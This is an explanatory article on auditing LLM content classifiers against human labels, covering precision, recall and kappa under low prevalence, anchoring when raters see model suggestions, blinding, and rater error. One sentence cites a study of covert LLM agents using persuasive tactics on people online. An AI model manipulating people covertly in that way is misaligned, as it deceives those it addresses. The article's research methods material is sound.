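# Human audits of LLM content classifiers: blind rating, borderline items and balanced samples

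## What does a human audit of an LLM classifier measure?

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM classifier is an LLM used to sort text. Given a definition and a post, it returns a category, such as "threat" or "no threat". Social scientists use LLM classifiers to code speeches and news articles, platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, and campaign groups use them to measure how much of a certain kind of material a site carries. These collections can contain millions of items, too many for people to read, so in a human audit people label a few hundred by hand and compare their labels with the model's.

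Checking classifiers against human labels is older than LLMs. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), researchers regarded earlier text-sorting software as a rough imitation of human reading and counted any disagreement with the hand labels as the software's mistake. That assumption is shakier with LLMs, but auditors still use the same basic procedure.

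### Why the labels need checking

An LLM that sorts one kind of content well may sort another badly, and nobody can reliably predict which. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from recent social science articles. In the median task, it matched the human label on 85% of items. But in nine of the tasks, it either missed at least half of the items it should have found or was wrong about more than half of the items it picked out. They argued that better models would still need checking, partly because people will keep writing ambiguous instructions.

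Models have improved a great deal since, but their scores still vary widely between tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 LLMs, including Claude Fable 5.1 and models of the GPT-5.6 family, on 18 labelling tasks. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average across categories of the F1 measure defined below, with a maximum of 100. The best model scored 92.5 on types of figurative language. On empathy in peer-support conversations, the best model scored 31.4, slightly below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples of the empathy task had reached 71.6, so the human labels follow some learnable convention that the LLMs apparently did not pick up from the prompt alone.

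A model's own confidence can't replace a human audit either. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that gives a probability with every label. On the empathy task, Jev labeled 78% of items with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 62% of those labels were wrong.

Errors like these affect the conclusions people draw from the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 LLMs to label the texts of 37 social science tasks, tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. The strongest models of the time led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that didn't exist. Better models reduced the risk but didn't remove it. They also reviewed 93 papers on LLM labelling, of which 85 recommended it and 48 of those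 disregarded validation.

### What the check consists of

An audit needs a written definition of the category, a sample of items, raters (the people who label the sample) and a comparison of the raters' labels with the classifier's.

The definition is usually a codebook, a document with rules and examples for each category. Pangakis and colleagues insist that raters and model use the same codebook, since otherwise the audit compares two different tasks. A codebook can be less complete than it looks. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite one for sorting politicians' statements about European Union summits into categories such as claims of credit and attempts to shift blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text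 reached about 0.43. The original coders probably shared part of the definition that the codebook left out, and an LLM gets only the written text.

In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) requires that the audit come after the prompt is final. A researcher who reads the model's mistakes, rewords the prompt and then scores the model on the same items will report a better result than new items would give.

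Each item gets a reference label, which is either one rater's label or several raters' labels combined. By convention, the audit treats this label as correct. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when the model and the reference label differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both readings. Strictly speaking, every number below therefore measures agreement with the reference labels.

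### The two-by-two table

Suppose that 5% of a collection of 100,000 posts truly belong to the category of interest, such as threats of violence. This share is called the prevalence. An LLM classifier flags the posts it judges positive. It catches 90% of the true positives and leaves 95% of the true negatives unflagged. Suppose also that we know the right label for every post, which no real auditor does.

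| | Flagged by the classifier | Left unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | 4,500 (true positives, TP) | 500 (false negatives, FN) | 5,000 |
| **Truly negative** | 4,750 (false positives, FP) | 90,250 (true negatives, TN) | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures are calculated from these four cells. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) collects the standard formulas.

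| Measure | Formula | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 4,500 / 5,000 | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90,250 / 95,000 | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 4,500 / 9,250 | 48.6% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 94,750 / 100,000 | 94.8% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 9,000 / 14,250 | 0.63 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.9475 − 0.8668) / (1 − 0.8668) | 0.61 |

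The classifier's precision is below 50%, meaning more than half of the posts it flags are false alarms, even though it is right about 90% of positives and 95% of negatives. Negatives far outnumber positives, so the 5% of 95,000 negatives that it gets wrong produce 4,750 false alarms, more than the 4,500 correct flags. Recall and specificity each use a single row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of positives and negatives. The other four measures combine the rows and change with the mix. Baygin and colleagues held recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 and varied only the prevalence. Precision was 0.889 when half the items were positive and 0.008 when one in a thousand was.

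Accuracy has the opposite fault of making the classifier look better than it is. A rule that flagged nothing would classify 95% of the invented posts correctly, slightly more than the classifier's 94.75%, but it would find none of the content the classifier is meant to find.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. It leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which category the analyst calls positive. For the same 100,000 labels in the example, F1 is 0.63 if the rare category is positive and 0.97 if ordinary posts are.

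Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The classifier flags 9.25% of posts, and 5% of all posts are truly positive. If the flags were unrelated to the true labels, both would be positive for 0.0925 × 0.05, or about 0.5% of posts, and both negative for 0.9075 × 0.95, or about 86.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.7%, which is 13.3 percentage points short of perfect agreement. The classifier's actual agreement is 8.1 points above chance, or 61% of the possible improvement, so kappa is 0.61.

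Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every item falls in one category, a few disagreements can then lower it sharply. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two vets who judged whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, yet kappa was only 0.18, because almost all the eyes passed. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between pass and fail, kappa rose to 0.77. They call the cut-offs for translating kappa into words such as "slight" or "excellent" somewhat arbitrary. Kappa is hard to interpret unless the share of items in each category is reported with it.

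### Three questions, three samples

People run audits to find out different things, and a sample that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

If a researcher wants to know whether the model applies the definition as people do, the natural measures are recall and specificity, together with a reading of the mistakes. The sample needs enough items of every category, which a simple random draw often doesn't provide. Two hundred random posts from the invented collection would include about ten actual positives, so one extra miss would lower the measured recall by about ten points. Törnberg gives 20 to 30 items per category as the practical minimum. Tai and Li wanted to see which categories a model confuses with which, and aimed for about 100 items per category in their final test.

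A moderator about to remove a post, or a journalist about to quote one as an example, only needs to know how far to trust a single flag. This is the classifier's precision, and it can be estimated from a random sample of the flagged posts alone. In the example, about 97 of 200 sampled posts would deserve the flag, but the sample would include none of the 500 positives that the classifier missed. A classifier with many categories needs a separate sample for each, because precision can vary widely between them. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three LLMs to sort 6,639 reports of AI-related incidents into 20 kinds of risk, and precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for the worst. They checked 323 classifications by hand to help estimate precision, and had a reviewer settle the labels of 1,200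 incidents to measure recall.

Finally, someone may want to know how much of the content exists. In the example, the raw count of flags puts the share at 9.25% when the truth is 5%, because the 4,750 false alarms far outnumber the 500 misses. This error grows as the content gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure rule-breaking content on Pinterest as a share of what users view. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all measured positives false.

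An audit for this purpose has to cover the whole collection, including unflagged posts, and the auditor must know each item's chance of selection. Misses among the unflagged posts are hard to estimate from a small sample. A random 200 of the 90,750 unflagged posts would contain one missed positive on average. Each audited post would represent about 454 posts in the collection (its sampling weight), so the estimated number of missed posts would be zero if the auditor found no misses, about 454 if they found one, and about 907 if they found two.

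### Three common design choices

Auditors also decide what the raters may see, which items count and how to fill the sample.

In blind rating, raters label each item without seeing the classifier's label, score or reasons, or one another's labels. This is meant to prevent anchoring, since a rater who has seen the model's answer may drift towards it. Lambros and Wilson note that the classifier's mistakes can then enter the answer key unnoticed. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of how markets react when US administrations talk about the central bank, blinded its raters in both respects and gave them the same definitions as the models.

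Many auditors exclude borderline items, whose category is unclear, because there seems to be no right label to check the classifier against. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), for example, reviewers relabelled 200 documents without seeing the model's output, and the final accuracy figure excluded five ambiguous ones. The items that remain after such exclusions are likely to be easier to classify than the collection as a whole.

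A balanced sample holds equal numbers of positives and negatives, as labelled by either the classifier or the human. It includes enough positives when a random draw would have too few, without requiring thousands of extra labels. *Jawboning the Fed* used a nearly balanced sample of 100 articles that the LLMs had labelled dovish (leaning towards lower interest rates), 75 hawkish and 75 irrelevant, because a random draw would have held too few hawkish and irrelevant articles. However, a balanced sample does not keep the collection's mix of categories, and precision, accuracy, F1 and kappa all depend on that mix.

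## Should raters see the model's label?

The quickest way to check a classifier is to show people its labels and ask which ones are wrong. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the persuasive tactics of covert LLM agents, did this for its most complex category. An LLM marked cognitive biases in online comments, and two raters judged its output for 400 of the comments, writing a justification where they disagreed. The researchers then created reference labels for each rater by copying the model's labels and flipping those the rater had marked as wrong.

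When raters review the model's label, it becomes the reference label unless someone objects, so anything that discourages objections raises the model's score. The main worry is anchoring, in which seeing the model's label pulls raters toward it. Blind rating guards against this, but it can take longer, and raters lose any help the model could offer.

### What suggestions do to the score

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, and preregistered their hypotheses. They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded group conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "employers" (as an influence on health decisions) and "mistrust or skepticism", and a quote could have several. Another 200 quotes, from conversations in Boston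 before the 2021 mayoral election, served as a partial replication. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

A control group saw only the quotes, while three other groups also saw GPT-4's proposed labels. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form. These three groups were free to ignore the labels.

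Few did. The table gives the share of GPT-4's proposed labels that the raters also chose.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with pre-highlighted labels. The heading that mentioned AI did little to stop raters from following the suggestions, since at least three raters in each of the three groups chose over 80% of them.

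GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its output was compared with the control group's labels, and 0.79 when the same output was compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model tested in the same way, went from 0.44 to 0.79. For one label, "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

The suggestions also changed the findings about New Yorkers. Unaided raters found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. Raters with suggestions found 19 such quotes, and the motivation tied for second place.

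GPT-4's suggestions didn't save raters time. They spent 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the results, since raters failed only about 12% of the comprehension checks, with no significant difference between the groups. Raters who had suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

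The task was deliberately ambiguous, and agreement among unaided raters was only low to moderate. The raters' own labels were the only answer key, so the study can't show whether the suggestions misled people or informed them. But the audit score depended heavily on which of the two groups supplied the reference labels.

Seeing the model's labels may sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. Their average agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. One specialist's agreement barely changed (0.60 to 0.62), while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84, though some of that gap may reflect the different transcripts. The sample was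 very small, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every specialist and every transcript. Unlike the online workers, the specialists worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

Both of these tasks involved a lot of interpretation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with clear right answers, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Reviewers accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the reviewer's attitude to AI, measured at least a week earlier, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. The score from an unblinded audit therefore depends partly on who reviews and on how much work it takes to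 disagree. The written justifications in *How Far Did They Go?* are extra work of this kind.

### The size of the distortion

The study of policy specialists gives a rough estimate of how many errors people accept. GPT-4's precision was 44.0% against the unaided specialists and 71.4% against the aided ones. Precision would rise by that much if specialists accepted about half of the suggestions they would have rejected when working alone. For the online workers, the same calculation, using the share of suggestions that at least three of five chose, gives an estimate of between two-thirds and four-fifths.

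In the invented collection of 100,000 posts, the classifier wrongly flags 4,750 posts and misses 500 threats. Suppose the raters would label every post correctly on their own, but accept half of the classifier's errors of each kind, the lower figure, when they see its labels. The audit would then count 2,375 false alarms as correct flags and 250 missed threats as correct negatives.

| Measure | Blind raters | Raters who accept half of the errors |
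|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.6% | 74.3% |
| Recall | 90% | 96.5% |
| Specificity | 95% | 97.4% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Share of posts labelled as threats | 5% | 7.1% |

Precision suffers most, because this classifier's flags contain so many errors to accept. In general, if raters accept a share *a* of the wrong flags, then

measured precision = true precision + *a* × (1 − true precision).

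An auditor who knew *a* could calculate the true precision, but can't determine *a* from the unblinded labels alone. One way to estimate it is to give a random part of the sample to blind raters. If precision is 48.6% in the blind part and 74.3% in the rest, then *a* is (74.3 − 48.6) / (100 − 48.6), or one half. The blind part already gives the auditor an undistorted estimate of precision, so *a* is mainly useful for correcting estimates from unblinded labels that someone has already paid for.

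### The case for showing the label

Some studies are more favourable to suggestions. In an early one, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to sort tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. Seven students worked unaided, seven saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and seven saw suggestions from a model that also kept learning from their own labels. On 60 tweets with expert labels, the unaided students were right 71% of the time, and their agreement with one another was 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The students with suggestions from the fixed model were right 91% of the time and had a kappa of 0.78. They also rejected more than a quarter of all suggestions, at about the same rate in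 both rounds, so they were evidently not accepting suggestions automatically.

However, the 60 test tweets were among the 200 that the researchers had used to train the model. Its suggestions were right for 97% of them, compared with 68% of expert-labelled tweets it had not been trained on. A student who copied every suggestion would have beaten the group's average. The result shows that good suggestions improve people's labels, but it is little evidence of how people respond to bad ones. Students may also have anchored on the model's suggestions for the other tweets. The model's most common error was to label unrelated tweets as "comments" on the measures, and students who saw its suggestions used the "comment" label for 41.5% of tweets, compared with 34.6% among unaided students.

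Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, tried rating with and without the model's labels visible and chose to show them. An LLM had marked Polish texts for 24 emotions and similar qualities. Two raters first corrected its labels on 40 texts, and agreement was 70% to 80%, both between the raters and with the model. When the raters then worked blind, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels again for the next 160 texts.

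This is weak evidence that blinding is unnecessary. The paper doesn't report how large the slight decrease was, and its only two raters had seen the model's labels on 40 texts before they worked blind. They also rated the 24 qualities by intuition, without definitions. Blind rating takes longer, but an audit is small. If each item takes a minute with the label shown, 300 items take five hours, compared with seven and a half hours blind.

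The best argument for assistance comes from content moderation. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in one of Google's review queues. For two weeks, moderators who had opted in saw highlights on the words an LLM had cited as grounds for its verdict. Their recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks and their precision 11 points higher, with more than 500 items in each period. The time per item didn't change significantly. The pilot had no control group, so a change in the incoming material could account for part of the gain. Still, it makes sense that highlights would help, because a slur or a coded phrase is easy to overlook in a long comment.

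A moderator can use the classifier's label if it leads to the right decision, but an audit needs reference labels that don't inherit the classifier's mistakes. More accurate labels can therefore make a worse reference. In the invented collection, raters who accept half of the classifier's errors and make no others mislabel 2,625 posts. Suppose that blind raters mislabel a random 3% of posts, or 3,000. Their labels put the classifier's precision at 48.7%, which is almost exactly right, while the more accurate labels put it at 74.3%. Random errors also cause problems, especially for recall, but an auditor can detect them by having several people label the same posts, whereas an error copied from the classifier looks like agreement.

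Google's pilot reflects this difference. To measure the LLM's own performance, Thomas and colleagues ran it in what they call shadow mode. For 30 days, a random sample of 2,700 items went both to the LLM and through the ordinary human process, and the LLM's verdicts did not affect the queue.

Raters can label blind and still get the model's help if they see its output afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed raters the model's output only after they had made their own judgement. Its output helped them find some clues they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. An auditor who works this way should save the first set of labels before showing raters the model's output, because only those labels are blind.

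### What to hide

Hiding the column with the model's labels is not enough, because raters can pick up the same information in other ways. A blind audit should conceal:

- the label and anything that stands in for it, such as a pre-ticked box, a colour or a file called "flagged_posts";
- the classifier's score, since "0.97" is as good as a label;
- its reasons, including highlighted passages like Google's. Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the suggestion itself was correct;
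- other raters' labels, until everyone has finished. Agreement between raters is useful as a sign of reliability only if they reached their answers separately;
- the order in which the classifier ranked the items. A list sorted by score begins with obvious positives and ends with obvious negatives, so each rater should get a freshly shuffled list;
- the group from which the auditor drew each item.

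The last of these is the easiest to get wrong, because an auditor who wants to estimate precision needs only flagged items and may send raters nothing else. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), for example, the researchers tuned their classifiers to miss very little, accepting many false alarms, and recruited people to verify a random sample of the flagged Reddit comments by coding which community norms each one broke. The sampling was sound, but when every item in a batch has the same machine label, anyone who knows how the researchers chose the batch knows every item's label, even if the screen shows only the text. Asking which norm a comment breaks also suggests that it breaks one.

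Raters may guess the model's label even if nobody tells them. In the invented collection, about one post in 20 is a threat, but among flagged posts it is nearly one in two. A rater who sees so many threats will soon suspect that the posts have already been filtered, and may label unclear ones as threats for that reason.

To hide the model's label from raters, an auditor can shuffle unflagged posts in with the flagged ones. An auditor who needs 200 flagged posts might add 200 unflagged ones and tell raters only that the batch contains some threats and some ordinary posts. Precision is still calculated from the flagged posts alone. The added posts double the labelling, but they can also reveal threats that the classifier missed.

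### How the mix of items shifts judgement

The mix of items in a batch affects even raters who know nothing about the classifier. In Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), people judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% for some participants, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent, or offered them money for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people called a narrower range of dots blue.

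The researchers found the same pattern with written material, which is closer to posts than dots are. Participants read 240 short research proposals, about as many items as in an ordinary audit, and decided whether to allow each study. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Judging whether a proposal is unethical is fairly similar to judging whether a post is a threat.

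An older line of research finds the opposite. People looking for something rare miss a larger share of it and usually raise fewer false alarms, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of breast screening, where perhaps 0.5% of images show cancer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

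The majority vote of seven students missed even more of the cancerous cells than individual students did. Voting corrects individual mistakes only when most raters are right. If each rater has less than an even chance of recognising a positive, adding raters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

If raters in the invented audit missed a random half of the threats, half of the classifier's correct flags would count as false alarms, and its measured precision would drop from 48.6% to 24.3%.

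When positives are rare, whether raters become looser or stricter about saying yes seems to depend largely on what they know. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) connected the two opposite effects to feedback, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviewed the later evidence. People who learn after each answer whether they were right, or who know in advance that positives are rare, become stricter. Without either kind of information, and without a clear standard for what counts as positive, they tend to become looser, though this effect is weaker and less consistent. In the 2025 paper's blood cell experiments, medical professionals who got feedback also became stricter, but less so than novices did.

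Audits fall between these conditions. Raters usually get no feedback while they label the sample, which favours a looser standard. But they often begin with a practice round that does give feedback, and professional threat monitors know that most posts are harmless. Practice can have a lasting effect. Novices who first worked with feedback, ending on a long run in which only 20% of cells were cancerous, stayed strict after the feedback stopped, even though half of the next cells were cancerous.

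Auditors can at least choose the mix of practice items. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20% of the images without feedback. People missed fewer of these when cancerous cells appeared in half of the feedback images rather than 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

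No mix of items is neutral, so an auditor can at best keep the mix the same for everything they want to compare. Suppose one rater gets a batch of flagged posts, 49% of them threats, and another gets a batch of unflagged posts, of which about one in 180 is a threat. The two may apply different standards to the same ambiguous post, and the auditor will mistake part of that difference for the classifier's performance. Shuffling both groups into a single list prevents both this error and the giveaway described above. The mix should also stay constant from the first item to the last. To check whether standards are drifting, the auditor can show raters a few ambiguous posts both early and late and see whether their labels change.

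### What blinding cannot fix

Hiding the model's label doesn't blind raters who already know the classifier well. Whoever wrote the prompt has usually read hundreds of the model's answers, may remember particular posts, and can often predict the model's label for a new one. Their labels also rest on assumptions that shaped the prompt but aren't in the codebook. Those labels can show whether the classifier does what its makers intended, but an outsider with only the codebook might disagree with both the prompt's writer and the classifier. At least some raters should therefore have had no part in building the classifier.

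Anchoring can also happen before labeling starts, while people are still choosing the categories. In an earlier stage of the study by Choi and colleagues, the four policy specialists drew up the list of topics. The two who worked without GPT-4's list produced a joint list of 27. The two who started from GPT-4's list ended up with 12, and mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics with no counterpart in GPT-4's list, among them policing and surveillance. If the model's list had become the codebook, even a fully blind audit would not have revealed that these five were missing.

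Raters who work from home can also ask a chatbot for the answers. This would tend to raise the classifier's score even if the chatbot uses a different model from the one under audit, because two models can agree with each other more than either agrees with people. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's, higher than either model achieved against unaided people. The auditor would see no sign that a rater had copied a model's answers.

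## How good do the human labels have to be?

Blind raters still make mistakes, and each mistake raises or lowers the classifier's measured performance. When positives are rare, even fairly careful raters can make a good classifier appear to miss half of them. If raters misread the same posts that the classifier does, a poor classifier can look excellent.

### How auditors make a reference label

Using one person's judgement as the reference label is cheapest, but the result then depends on who that person is. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to label the emotions of people writing about relatives who had come to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory. Two of the authors separately labelled 100 of the posts. The model's recall for disgust was 92% against one author's labels and 77% against the other's, and its average kappa across four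 emotions was 0.71 against one and 0.50 against the other. An audit with only one rater would not have revealed these differences.

A majority vote of three people takes three times as much labelling, and corrects any mistake that only one of them makes. It also hides how close the votes were. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. Three experts judged whether each of 200 responses favoured the Chinese government's official account of its subject. Pairs of experts agreed on 65% of responses on average. Together with the paper's other figures, this implies that all three experts answered yes for 21 responses, exactly two did for 20, and only one did for 85.

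The share of responses with official framing is therefore 10.5% if the vote must be unanimous, 20.5% by majority, and 63% if one expert is enough. Yang and colleagues used the majority vote. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the LLMs they were checking, flagged only 18 of the 41 majority positives, and they concluded that its counts were too low. But Opus flagged 21 responses in all, the same number as a unanimous vote would, so that conclusion depends partly on the voting rule.

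Raters can also settle disagreements by discussion, as Doan and colleagues did when they sorted topics into stages of radicalisation. Discussion catches slips and exposes gaps in the codebook, but it requires all the raters at the same time, and the most senior or most confident person may prevail. The agreed label doesn't show whether any of this happened, so raters should save their separate labels before they talk.

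Some items need expert raters, such as a threat phrased in gang slang, and experts cost more per hour. But expertise doesn't make a vague category clear. Yang's three experts split two to one on just over half of the responses.

To get a three-person majority with fewer labels, two people can label every item and a third can label only the items on which they differ. If each rater mislabels a random 5% of items, two raters will differ on 9.5% of them, so 300 items need about 630 labels instead of 900. The third rater needs to see every item on which the first two differ, whatever the classifier's label. Rechecking only the items where the human label differs from the classifier's would miss the mistakes that people and classifier share.

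### What random mistakes do to the score

Suppose a blind rater mislabels a random 5% of the threats and a random 5% of the harmless posts in the invented collection. The rater correctly labels 4,750 of the 5,000 threats, but also labels 4,750 of the 95,000 harmless posts as threats. Half of the posts labeled as threats are therefore harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only 50%. The classifier here flags 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless ones, so its measured recall is 47.5%.

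In general, if *w* is the share of the rater's positives that are truly positive, then

measured recall = *w* × true recall + (1 − *w*) × false-alarm rate.

| Posts the rater mislabels | Share labelled as threats | Measured recall, random sample | Measured recall, half the sample truly threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| 3% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 87.5% |
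| 5% | 9.5% | 47.5% | 85.8% |

The last column is much less affected because its sample has fewer harmless posts for the rater to mislabel. With a 5% error rate, only 5% of the posts the rater labels as threats in that sample are actually harmless, compared with half in the random sample.

Almost all the error in measured recall comes from harmless posts that the rater labels as threats. A rater who missed a random 5% of the threats but never labeled a harmless post as a threat would leave measured recall at 90%, because the rater would miss the same share of the threats the classifier caught as of those it didn't. When a category is rare, raters who apply the label too readily are therefore the main concern in measuring recall.

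Measured precision is 48.8% in this example, close to the true 48.6%, because about half of the flagged posts are threats and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the classifier's true precision were 95%, the same rater's mistakes would lower the measured figure to 90.5%.

Majority votes help a great deal if raters make mistakes independently. If three raters each mislabel 5% of posts, their majority label is wrong on only 0.7%, and measured recall rises to 79.6%. Using five raters raises recall to 88.2% but costs five times as much as using one.

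An auditor who knows the error rate *e* can also correct the figures. In any group of posts,

true positives = (posts labelled positive − *e* × all posts in the group) / (1 − 2*e*).

The rater labels 9,500 posts in the collection as threats, so the corrected count is (9,500 − 5,000) / 0.9, or 5,000 true threats. The rater labels about 4,512 of the 9,250 flagged posts as threats, and the same formula gives 4,500 true threats among them. Dividing 4,500 by 5,000 gives the true recall of 90%.

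To estimate *e*, the auditor can have two people label the same items. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the items. Improving the labels is safer than correcting for their errors, though, because the correction is extremely sensitive to *e* when positives are rare. An auditor who estimated the error rate at 4% instead of 5% would get a recall of 75%, and an estimate of 6% would give an impossible 113%.

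### Mistakes that raters and classifier share

In practice, the same posts often mislead both the rater and the classifier, whereas so far we have assumed that their mistakes are unrelated. A hurried rater and an LLM may both mistake a quoted song lyric for a threat, and both may miss a threat that only the victim would recognise. This can happen even if the rater never sees the classifier's label.

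When the rater and the classifier make the same mistake, it counts as agreement and raises the score. In the table below, the rater always mislabels 5% of the threats and 5% of the harmless posts, and only the overlap with the classifier's mistakes changes.

| Rater's mistakes | Measured recall | Measured precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 48.6% | 0.61 |
| 5%, independent of the classifier's | 47.5% | 48.8% | 0.43 |
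| 5%, half of them shared with the classifier | 71.1% | 73.0% | 0.69 |
| 5%, all shared with the classifier | 97.4% | 100% | 0.99 |

When half of the mistakes are shared, the audit understates recall and overstates precision. So an auditor who knows only that the raters are "95% accurate" can't tell whether the classifier is better or worse than it looks.

Extra raters from the same pool won't solve this if they all misread the same posts. They will agree with one another, and the estimate of *e* from their disagreements will be too low. It is more useful to have part of the sample labeled by someone with different knowledge, such as a member of the community that wrote the posts.

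### Human agreement as a yardstick

Since the true labels are unknown, auditors often compare how well the classifier agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort people's messages to a chatbot into "directive" ones, which just give an order, and "collaborative" ones, which build on the chatbot's previous answer. Three people labelled 100 messages using the same definitions as the model. Their agreement with one another was 0.51 on Fleiss' kappa. The model's kappa against their majority label was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.40 on the study's three tasks, and 0.27 overall.

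A majority label should be easier to match than one person's, because voting removes some individual mistakes, so the closest like-for-like comparison is with individual raters. The model scored 0.25 to 0.30 against them, which made it clearly a worse substitute for one of these raters than another would have been. The result doesn't show whether a better prompt or a stronger model would have closed the gap.

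Morabito and colleagues found that people who expected a weak chatbot wrote more collaborative messages on one task. These errors could have exaggerated that effect if the classifier tends to mislabel short messages as orders, because the people who expected a strong chatbot also wrote shorter messages on that task. Morabito and colleagues argue that the errors could only have weakened the finding, since the classifier had no information about what each person expected and so must have erred equally in every group. But its errors could still differ between groups if they depend on message length.

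They also describe human agreement as a ceiling for the model, but a model can exceed it. In the invented collection, two raters who each mislabel a random 5% of posts have a kappa of 0.45 with each other. A perfect classifier would have a kappa of 0.63 with either of them, because only the rater makes mistakes.

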